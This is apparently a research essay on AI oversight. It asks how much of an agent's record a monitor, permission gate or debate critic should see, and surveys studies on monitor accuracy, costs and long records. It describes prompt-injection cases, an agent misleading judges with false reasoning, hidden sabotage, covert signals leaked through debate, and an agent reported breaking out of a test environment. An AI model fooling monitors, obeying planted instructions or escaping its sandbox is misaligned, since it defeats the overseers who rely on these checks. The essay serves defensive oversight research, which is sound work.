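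Reasoning can also become less informative without any change in the monitor's access. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested small looped models, which pass each piece of text through the same layers several times. They gave a model logic questions with a hint at the answer and told it not to mention the hint. A monitor then read the model's reasoning to see whether it had used the hint. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, the monitor's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Some other tasks showed little change, and looped models were generally no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

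Reasoning also can't fully replace the rest of the record. In one of OpenAI's tests, the monitor had to decide whether the agent had obtained the user's consent before acting. The reasoning-only monitor made some of its errors because the agent was relying on approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage while doing ordinary coding work, and monitors that saw its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. A monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had designed it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms.

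### Code reviewers and the rest of the repository

Code review involves a different kind of partial view. A reviewer can read only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, or also read the surrounding code. The programmer or coding agent who wrote the change could have read all of the code.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) had eight models review 100 proposed changes to open-source projects. The models saw the diff with a short summary, then with details of related code added, and then with outlines of the tests as well. A combined score rewarded them for finding problems that human reviewers had raised and penalised them for making things up. All eight scored lower with the fullest view than with only the diff and summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122.

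The extra material didn't help even with problems that depend on surrounding code, where Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.09. Kumar concludes that the models couldn't keep their attention on the changed lines. But the fullest view was only about 2,500 tokens long, compared with 2,000 for the smallest, and about 40% of it was meant for the diff, so the added material may have displaced some of the change. Anthropic also got worse results when it gave its gate a fuller view.

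Who selects the extra material also matters. *AACR-Bench* (2026) traces the error in one failed review to a search tool that supplied irrelevant code. This left the model no better off than with the diff alone, and it could reliably catch only problems like spelling mistakes and style violations. The study suggests that reviewers do better when they can look up what they need.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave each AI reviewer a sandboxed copy of the whole repository, which it could search and run. The reviewers examined code changes that had introduced bugs, which people later found and confirmed, but the researchers didn't tell them there was a bug to find. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments.

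The study had no comparison group that saw only the diff, but it does show how often the diff would have been enough. About 46% of the bugs in the open-source projects were visible in the diff, compared with 23% in two large private repositories at one company, where reviewers did up to 25.5% worse. Even when reviewers had the whole repository, their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors.

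A reviewer with full access may still not look in the right place. A prompt that encouraged more exploration raised detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% higher cost, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Yang and colleagues also found that some reviewers believed a misleading description of a change. A critic could likewise believe an agent's misleading account of an email, even if it could read the inbox.

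### Tool outputs on their own

These experiments hide different parts of the record. The support desk study hides the agent's thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenAI hides only the reasoning from its action-only monitors, and both the tool calls and outputs from its reasoning-only monitors. None of the experiments hides only the tool outputs, where the accounts agent's warning email would appear.

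The support desk's design does show when the outputs would matter. The table lists the minimum a reviewer would need to establish each fault, in addition to the request, the reply and the shop's procedure.

| Fault | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order twice and never reading the policy | Tool calls |
| Paying a refund without checking eligibility | Tool calls |
| Stopping early | Tool calls |
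| Claiming to have done something it didn't do | Tool calls |
| Asking for the policy on an invented product code | Tool outputs |
| Refunding more than the policy allows | Usually tool outputs |

The order lookup's output shows the real product code, and the eligibility check's output shows the permitted refund. The planted faults leave the agent's reply unchanged, so it still states the permitted amount, and a reviewer who can see the tool calls could notice that the agent paid a different amount. A real agent's reply would probably state the amount it paid. When a model ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies did so.

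An invented warning email is most like the invented product code, because a critic would need the tool output to catch either one. The 14B model caught all 50 invented codes when it could see every step, but it could also see the agent's thoughts, so the result doesn't show how much the outputs helped. Removing only the outputs from the same runs would show how many of the invented codes the model could still catch.

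## When is a critic safer for not seeing everything?

Google and Anthropic both deliberately withhold tool outputs from the critics they run. A critic that reads what the agent read can be misled by the same content. For example, if a web page contains a prompt injection that took over the agent, it may also take over the critic. If the critic also reads the agent's explanation, that explanation may persuade it to accept a bad action.

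### Instructions planted in the evidence

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier emails a company, and the email contains instructions for AI systems to treat a new bank account as verified. The company's accounts agent obeys and proposes a payment to that account. A critic that opens the email to check the agent's account of events reads the same instructions, and may well make the same mistake if it runs on a similar model. If the critic sees only the request and the proposed payment, it doesn't read the instructions, but it can still notice that nobody in finance mentioned this bank account.

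In a similar coding example from Anthropic, an agent reads a file telling it to send stored secrets to an outside web address, and it does so. The gate never sees the file and doesn't need to, because sending secrets to a stranger goes against the user's wishes whatever the file said.

It's harder to say how often an injection gets past a gate that does read tool outputs. OpenAI's Codex reviewer sees the relevant ones, and in tests by Trębacz and colleagues it refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure was 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering, mostly because the reviewer rated some of those actions too minor to block. Red-teamers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. A gate that reads tool outputs can evidently still refuse most injected actions, but these tests didn't compare it with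 a reviewer that couldn't see them.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer. Without a gate, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against Sol. The Codex reviewer therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but Anthropic's gate had almost none to stop, so the comparison can't show which gate was given the better information.

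### Explanations that mislead a critic

An agent can also mislead a critic by misdescribing genuine evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 records of AI agents using websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged, then asked AI judges whether each agent had completed its task. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March, and the judge correctly marked the run as a failure. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the website had confirmed the right date, the same judge marked the run as a success.

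False claims of progress made two of the judge models, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, accept 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs. A more confident tone, with no new claims, raised acceptance by 5 to 10 points. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect of false claims from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges that were harder to mislead often missed more of the real successes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare claims with screenshots more carefully.

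A critic can't protect itself just by watching for pushy language. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), three AI models rated explanations produced with 41 techniques for their use of tactics such as flattery, urgency and appeals to authority. The ratings had almost no correlation with how much the explanations misled the judges. A plain false sentence, such as one saying that the website had confirmed the date, may mislead a judge as much as pushy language does.

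The judges in *Gaming the Judge* already had the screenshots that exposed the lie, so they would have done better without the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, caught more misbehaviour when they could read the agent's reasoning. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on why the agent wrote the reasoning, since an agent may reveal a bad motive when thinking candidly but hide it when writing for a reviewer. Anthropic regards checks with and without access to the reasoning as complementary, because a gate that can't read it may catch a harmful action by an agent that conceals its motive, and a monitor that can read it may catch a bad motive behind a harmless-looking action.

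### Google's critic for Chrome

Google announced its User Alignment Critic in December 2025 to check the actions of the Gemini agent in Chrome. As Parker describes it, a planning model reads the web page and proposes the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping basket. The critic, a separate Gemini model, decides from metadata alone whether that step serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the step, it gives the planner feedback and the planner tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user. A variant of the critic also decides whether a new website is relevant before the agent may go there.

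Parker defends the design by saying that the critic "has less context, but it also has a simpler job". That seems right when the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent starts moving money. It's less clear when the agent puts a blue shirt in the basket and says it did so because the red one has sold out. Buying a shirt serves the user's goal, and the critic can't check the page to see whether the red one was available.

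The design keeps web content from poisoning the critic directly. A hostile page can still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner that read the page chooses the action the critic judges. Chrome therefore also uses a classifier to check every page for injections, and the agent is supposed to stop before making a payment or sending a message so that the user can approve the action or take over.

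Google has said little about how well the critic works. Parker describes automated tests in which hostile websites try to derail the agent, and says the attack success rate guides engineering changes, but doesn't give the rate. Berschadski (2026) confirms in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic is part of Chrome's auto browse feature and still sees only metadata. Berschadski also mentions automated testing and rewards of up to $20,000 for people who find breaches, but gives no results. Without a miss rate or a false alarm rate, the argument for Chrome's critic rests on its design.

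### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. It replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

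Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the classifier that reviews its actions, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve them. It also hides tool outputs, because hostile text arrives through them. A separate probe scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, take over the agent, and lead it to an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that never saw the attack.

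The classifier has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
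| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

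In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Hidden evidence had little to do with these misses, because the classifier had the user's exact words and interpreted them too broadly.

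When Anthropic also showed the critic the agent's messages and the tool outputs, results on the overeagerness test got worse, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. It suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. This is the best published evidence that a critic can do better by seeing less, but it's hard to apply elsewhere. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so either the messages or the outputs could have caused the decline. A critic of the held payment could do without the agent's messages, but it needs the email.

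The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked too many legitimate ones. Users' messages are therefore worth including, even though they sometimes mislead it about consent.

### What auto mode can't check

To protect against injections, Anthropic accepts that its gate can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it made up. In another example, from Anthropic's configuration guide, the agent runs a command that reports that a code repository is public. The classifier receives the command but not its output, so the user may have to specify that the repository is public.

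The rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes* partly make up for such gaps. If the agent tries to delete everything in a folder named by a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the folder's actual name. Similarly, if a user says to wait for a review before deploying, only the user can lift that restriction, even if the agent believes the review has happened. In effect, the agent has to show that an action is allowed, and its unsupported statements don't count.

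Claude Code also looks up some facts for the classifier. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes on the result. More context of this kind seems to help. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment and clearer rules on sharing data. Anthropic made both changes together, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the information, but the classifier had probably been given too little of it before.

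Anthropic's description of what the classifier sees applies to requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions instead, as part of its ordinary exchanges with the agent's model.

### Tired people and ambiguous requests

Before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approvers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six of those it allowed.

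The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had less to lose in a test environment than someone whose own files were at risk, but ordinary users aren't very vigilant either and approve 97% of such requests. The experiment is good evidence for using a critic that doesn't get tired. It provides little evidence about how much the critic should see, because Anthropic didn't compare classifiers that saw different amounts of information.

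An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. It examined 253 actions on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review.

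Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it blocked 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the good ones, so a block carried almost no information about whether the action was bad. A critic that objected at random about 30% of the time would have done equally well.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The test also came before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. It didn't vary what the classifier could see, so it can't show whether tool outputs would have helped. They might have helped in some cases, since an action's consequences often depend on what the agent found. But if a request leaves the permitted scope open, tool outputs can't settle what the user meant, and the gate would do better to ask.

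### Authorised actions with false reasons

These gates mainly check whether the user authorised the action. The evidence for that is mostly in the user's messages, which a gate can read without opening an untrusted page. A debater often has to dispute whether the agent's reasons are true, and the evidence for that is usually in the tool outputs.

An action can pass the first check and fail the second. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes an agent that has to choose between two software packages to add to a project. The description of one, poolwarden, falsely states that its competitor, connreef, is no longer actively developed. The agent believes this and installs poolwarden. The publisher posted the false statement under its own name, and the description contains no instructions, so there is no injection.

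Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences and found that none would distinguish this statement from ordinary marketing. A check on the text's origin passes it because publishers may write their own descriptions. A check on its influence passes it because descriptions are supposed to affect the choice. A check on the user's goal passes it because the user wanted this kind of package. The user still gets the wrong package, even though each check is correct about what it tests.

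The proposed remedy is to check "standing", meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but not announce that someone else's has been abandoned. A computer can check this by looking up who owns each package, without determining whether the claim is true. In tests, a gate based on standing stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have worked and interfered with none of 348 honest choices. In another test, which only labelled each description with its publisher's name, all 72 attacks succeeded, and the agents repeated the label but still believed the claim.

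In the held-payment case, a supplier has standing to report the theft of its own bank account, but a rival doesn't. A critic that knew who had sent the email could object to a rival's warning without reading it. Checking standing wouldn't help if the supplier's own report was false, because Louck and colleagues' check lets through false claims that speakers make about themselves. It also wouldn't show that the agent had misread a message in which the supplier merely announced a change of bank.

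### From a gate to an opposing debater

Suppose a gate like Chrome's reviewed the accounts agent. It would be useful if the agent tried to change a supplier's bank details, since nobody in finance had asked for that. But it would treat holds based on true warnings and invented ones alike. If finance allows holds for suspected fraud, the gate passes all 1,000 holds, including the 50 based on invented emails. If finance has only asked for payment, the gate may block all 1,000.

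A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a critic with the full view catches 90% of bad actions when the evidence is honest and none when it contains an injection. Let $\lambda$ be the share of bad actions that involve an injection. The critic then catches $0.9(1-\lambda)$ of all bad actions. A critic with a narrow view, which catches a share $b$ whether or not there is an injection, does better when

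$$b>0.9(1-\lambda),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \lambda>1-\frac{b}{0.9}.$$

Suppose also that both critics wrongly object to 2% of good actions. If the dispute is about authorisation, the narrow view might still allow a critic to catch 80% of the bad ones. It's then the better choice once injections account for more than 11% of bad actions. If the dispute is about whether an email exists, a critic that can't see the inbox objects to true and invented emails equally often, so it catches only 2% of the inventions. The narrow view is then better only if injections account for nearly 98% of bad actions. (The calculation assumes that an injection makes the critic keep quiet. An attacker who wanted to stop a legitimate payment might make it object instead, which would count further against the full view.)

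A gate's mistakes also tend to do less harm than a debater's in the payment case. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A gate can therefore block whatever it can't verify with little harm. But if an opposing debater persuades the finance manager to release a payment because nobody has proved the warning, the money may go to a thief.

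A debate can't use Anthropic's other precaution, removing the agent's prose, because the opponent has to answer the agent's argument and the judge has to hear it. An opposing debater may be harder to persuade than the judges in *Gaming the Judge*, since its task is to win the argument rather than give a fair verdict, though that experiment didn't include an opposing debater. If so, the risk of persuasion falls mainly on the finance manager. When the critic can't see the inbox, the manager still hears the agent's account but has less help testing it.

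Assigning a critic to oppose the agent doesn't protect it from injections, because instructions planted in a hostile email could take over a debater as easily as any other reader. But withholding the email from the critic doesn't keep it out of the debate, since the agent can quote it in its own defence. If the judge is an AI model, the planted instructions may then reach the judge.

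## What does full access cost, and what does it expose?

Prompt injection is one reason to limit what a critic sees. Another is that the critic's reading costs money, and a third is that the record may contain information a company would rather not copy.

### The price of reading

AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record. A critic that reads the record once, at the end, reads 200,000 tokens. That's cheap, but by then any stolen money has gone. A critic that rereads the whole record before every action reads 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second time, and so on:

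$$1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+200)=1{,}000\times\frac{200\times 201}{2}=20.1\text{ million}.$$

If the critic sees only 100 tokens per step, perhaps the tool call without its output, the total falls to about 2 million tokens. Both totals grow with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long takes about four times as many tokens to review.

Caching greatly reduces the bill. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less to reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million to store text for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to reread it.

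| What the critic reads | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record, once at the end | 200,000 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| The whole record, before every action | 20.1 million | $160.80 | $5.98 |
| 100 tokens per step, before every action | 2.01 million | $16.08 | $0.60 |
| The whole record, before 14 risky actions | About 1.4 million | About $11 | About $3.40 |

With caching, the full view costs less than the narrow view does without it. If the critic writes 500 tokens per action, including its reasoning, its output adds $4 per run to either view at $40 per million tokens. Full access then costs $9.98 per run and the narrow view $4.60, so the ratio falls from about ten to one to about two to one.

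These savings depend on the agent working quickly. If ten minutes pass while it waits for a reply, the stored text expires, and keeping it for an hour costs $16 per million tokens instead of $10. If earlier text changes, the provider must also reprocess everything after it, so a system that rewrites its summary of the run before each action would lose most of the savings.

The last row of the table covers a critic that reviews only risky actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, 7.2% of actions went to review. At that rate, the critic would review about 14 of these 200 actions. The cached figure assumes one-hour storage because the reviews are further apart. But a filter has to recognise which actions are risky, and it might never send a payment hold to the critic, because putting a payment on hold moves no money.

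Another option is a quick filter that reads 100 tokens per step and passes suspicious actions to a reviewer with the whole record. The first stage of Anthropic's auto mode flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. At that rate, 17 of the 200 actions would reach the reviewer, and the filter and reviewer together would read about 3.7 million tokens. This can cost more than having the reviewer read the whole record at every step. If the cache expires before each of the 17 reviews, they cost about $14 in total, compared with $5.98 for 200 cached reviews.

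It would also miss most invented emails, because a filter that can't see the inbox flags true and invented warnings equally often. If the filter flags 8.5% of warnings, the reviewer sees only about four of the 50 invented ones among 1,000 held payments, however good it is at spotting them.

Shortening debates can also save money. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for the model pairs where debate helped, a single critique with no rebuttals led to the same verdict as a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The critic there had the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the result supports cutting rounds but not access. A critic who can't see the agent's inbox may need the extra rounds more, since questioning the agent is one of the few ways it can expose a lie.

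### Critics and very long records

A critic with access to 200,000 tokens may not read them all. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers tools to open and search agents' logs and asked them to find out why the agents had failed. On one set of logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 tokens before answering.

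The researchers then told it, over three more turns, to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. It read about 4,000 more tokens, and its score rose from 0.482 to 0.543 out of 1. The average cost rose from $1.59 to $3.43 per log. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.488. A majority vote of four separate reviews cost $6.52 and scored 0.430, worse than a single review. On another set of logs, with a median length of 286,000 tokens, the extra searching raised the score from 0.471 to 0.608, though it didn't help with the longest third.

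More searching can also hurt performance when there is little left to find. On logs of about 2,400 tokens, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. Raj and colleagues think the reviewer treated the repeated prompts as pressure to change its answer.

People have similar trouble with long records. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Raj and colleagues, investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

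A debater also has to locate the fault, which seems especially hard in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and the task is to find the step that introduced the decisive error. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum but not the hotel prices.

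When the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each log in a single prompt, it named the right step 7.6% of the time. The best method reached 24.1% by summarising the log in segments, picking out suspicious steps, rereading their original text, and checking whether an earlier instruction had already contained the error. The right answer isn't always obvious, since two people who annotated the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

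*DeFA* (2026) compares runs of different lengths within one benchmark. Its method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

In a debate, the agent's citations help the critic decide what to check. If the agent defends a hold by citing an emailed warning, the critic knows which email to open. The citations don't help the critic find evidence that the agent leaves out, such as a second email withdrawing the warning.

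Reviewers in these tests also knew that something had gone wrong, whereas a critic usually has to notice it unprompted. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that three leading models missed dangerous actions two to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, though reviewing more frequently helped. A single reading at the end may therefore be cheap partly because it is less thorough.

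Record length doesn't affect every model equally. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short records did little better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short records predicted the drop. When the record contained nothing that could separate good runs from bad ones, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, so longer records didn't make up for the missing evidence.

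### How much the judge has to read

The judge's reading can be far smaller than the critic's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the "debate query complexity" of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The count covers bits from both the input and the debaters' statements, but it ignores how much the debaters read and write. For a question $f$ about an input of $n$ bits, the main result is

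$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f : DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

The left side is PSPACE with extra help that depends only on the input's length, and covers everything that debate can decide efficiently. For all these questions, doubling the input's length adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge must read.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, has fewer than $2^\ell$ places it could look. If the answer might depend on any of the $n$ input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so $\ell$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. For a million input bits, that's about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

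The proof for random choices has a consequence for private observations. Imagine two inboxes that are identical except that only one contains the warning email. The agent argues as an honest agent would if the email existed, and the critic argues as an honest critic would if it didn't. The same exchange could then come from either inbox, so a judge can't decide from the arguments alone, and the finance manager would have to check the inbox for the email.

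The debaters still do the work that the judge avoids. In the 200-step run, this kind of debate would give the manager less to read, but the critic would still use 20 million tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open whether debates between real language models would show similar savings.

They also leave open how to count questions that require human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) aims to keep those questions few, but its debaters and judge can all consult the same source of judgement.

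### A second place for secrets to leak

An agent's tool outputs contain whatever it opened, which may include passwords, customer data or trade secrets. A critic with the full view gets a copy of all of it. If another company runs the critic, the data could also leak through that company's staff, logs or weak security.

A compromised critic could leak more if it is allowed to write text. An opposing debater could put a password in a sentence. A gate that only allows or blocks actions sends one bit per action, or 200 bits over the run. That is enough to encode a random 16-character password, which takes about 105 bits, but somebody would have to watch the decisions and know the encoding.

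Secrets can also leak when the critic is trustworthy and the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many different pieces of evidence could show that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater picks evidence that also points to poor maintenance. It wins with a correct claim, and the judge learns something that nobody asked about. Similarly, the accounts agent could justify a hold by quoting the one line of a genuine email that also reveals a supplier's confidential plans.

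Holland and colleagues measure this in a version of debate where the agent works through a computation and states a probability at each step. The critic can challenge a figure that differs too much from its own estimate. Both sides estimate by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors, and the agent can hide a signal within that tolerance. If the secret $Q$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and $\bar p_t$ is the agent's honest estimate at step $t$, it reports

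$$\hat p_t=\bar p_t+\Delta Q.$$

A small enough shift $\Delta$ barely affects the chance of a correct verdict. But over $T$ rounds, the information that the judge's view contains about $Q$ grows at least in proportion to

$$h\cdot\min(1,\Delta^2T),$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$. Twice as many rounds leak about twice as much, until there is nothing left to learn.

In this model the leak is slow. For the least error-sensitive computations the theorem covers, the safe shift is below 1/2,400, so $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. This is a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the constant. Debaters using ordinary language have much more freedom in what they say and could probably reveal a secret in a few sentences. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with AI models.

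As a partial remedy, the critic can look for a consistent shift across many rounds. Averaging over $W$ rounds lets it detect a shift of about $1/(d\sqrt W)$, where $d$ measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors. Over 100 rounds, it can detect a shift a tenth as large as it could in one round. This gives the judge more work, and it limits this way of leaking but doesn't guarantee confidentiality.

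The remedy also requires a critic that can make its own estimates from the same source as the agent. Denying the critic access to the inbox removes one possible source of leaks, but a critic with access is the party best placed to notice if the agent is leaking information to the judge. Whether or not the critic has access, shorter debates and limits on who may read the transcripts afterwards would help limit leaks.

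### Special advocates

British courts have a procedure for evidence that the government won't show to the other side. The excluded party and their lawyers leave the room, and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, stays to argue for them. Both the special advocate and the judge have read the secret evidence. Parliament created special advocates in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed hearings available in civil cases more generally.

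In debate terms, the special advocate is an opponent with full access. The courts protect the secrets by restricting whom the advocate can talk to. Under Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules, special advocates who have received the secret material can't discuss the case with the excluded party unless the court permits it, and the government can object to the request. The party may still write to the advocate through a lawyer, but without the court's permission the advocate can only acknowledge the letter.

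As a result, the advocate knows the evidence but can't ask the person most likely to have an answer to it. The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). If the government openly alleges that a man attended a training camp at a particular place and time, he can offer an alibi without seeing the secret evidence. But one detainee knew only that large sums had passed through his bank account. The evidence linking the money to terrorism stayed secret, so the court held that he couldn't effectively challenge the case against him.

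Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. The Supreme Court decided in *Tariq* (2011) that this minimum doesn't apply to every kind of case.

In a 2011 response to a government consultation, special advocates called closed procedures inherently unfair and complained of late disclosure and of having no practical way to call their own evidence. They also aren't responsible to the people they represent, who can't dismiss them for doing the job badly.

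A critic working under similar rules could read the accounts agent's inbox and argue that the supplier should be paid. It might notice that the warning email came from an unfamiliar address. But it couldn't ask the supplier whether the email was theirs, which is the easiest way to find out.

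## Which arrangements fall between full access and none?

The rules for special advocates are one compromise over secret evidence, and the operator of an AI critic has other options. The operator can release the agent's observations one at a time, let the critic make its own observations, or have another model read the agent's observations first. The operator can also inspect a random sample of runs or limit the effect of the critic's objections.

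### Disclosure on request

In one arrangement, the critic starts with a narrow view of the agent's observations and asks for particular items as the argument goes on. The environment's own log supplies them, so the agent can't edit what the critic receives. If the accounts agent cites a warning email, the critic asks for the tool output that contained it, and the log returns the email or returns nothing. The log can therefore show whether the agent saw the email, which debaters couldn't establish by argument alone any more than they could establish how an unseen coin landed.

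The agent must not be able to tamper with such a log. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a program that sits between an AI model and its tools, runs as a separate process and keeps a hash-chained log. Each entry in a hash-chained log includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. For a debate, the log would have to record the tools' outputs as well as the calls to them.

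*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) raises the question of who should bear the uncertainty when a record contains nothing on the point in dispute. The answer depends on how often real emails go missing, as it also does when the agent fails to attach an email. Suppose an agent places 1,000 holds, each citing an email, and 50 of those emails are invented. If the log misses one real email in ten, only about a third of the cited emails not found in the log are inventions. If it misses one in 1,000, 98% of them are.

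Requests also limit how much the critic has to read and keep other suppliers' messages private. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a complete raw transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe", and its design instead stores categories, reason codes and document fingerprints. If someone later produces the email, a fingerprint can confirm that it is the one the agent read.

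This arrangement is weak because the critic must know what to ask for. The agent's defence mentions the warning, but not the second email in which the supplier withdrew it. An index would help, and *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes records from which an auditor can list the hidden items and the reason for hiding each one. A critic that saw two messages from the supplier on the list would ask for both. But if the agent never opened the second email, the log of its run won't contain it. Any email the critic requests can also contain planted instructions.

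*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, has audit agents that search a run's saved record and open more detail as they need it. One version can use only that record. Another can rerun an analysis to check a reported result, and it saves its work in a separate folder to keep the original unchanged.

### Fresh observation

A critic that can make its own observations depends less on what the agent chose to open. With a read-only login to the inbox, it could find the withdrawal email that the agent never read and look up the supplier's earlier messages for comparison.

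In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that could inspect a copy of the agent's environment, restored to a chosen step. They told the critic to check the work there but to "only read; change nothing", though any change would have affected only the copy. If the critic found a fault, it sent the agent a critique and a corrected next step. Otherwise it stayed silent.

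The researchers compared this critic with three other ways of correcting an agent, intervening at every step before the last in 1,864 runs. On tasks in simulated apps, intervening at a random step of a run that would have succeeded anyway lowered average scores with every method. The most harmful method lowered one agent's average score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other agent's by 0.32.

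The most reliable method was an adviser that read the run so far and notes on the agent's common failures, but had no access to the environment. This result suggests that a critic with live access can still do harm if it intervenes too freely. It doesn't show that live access is useless, because the methods differed in other ways and the critique went to the agent instead of a judge. Li and colleagues got better results by learning when to intervene and limiting how many successful runs they disturbed.

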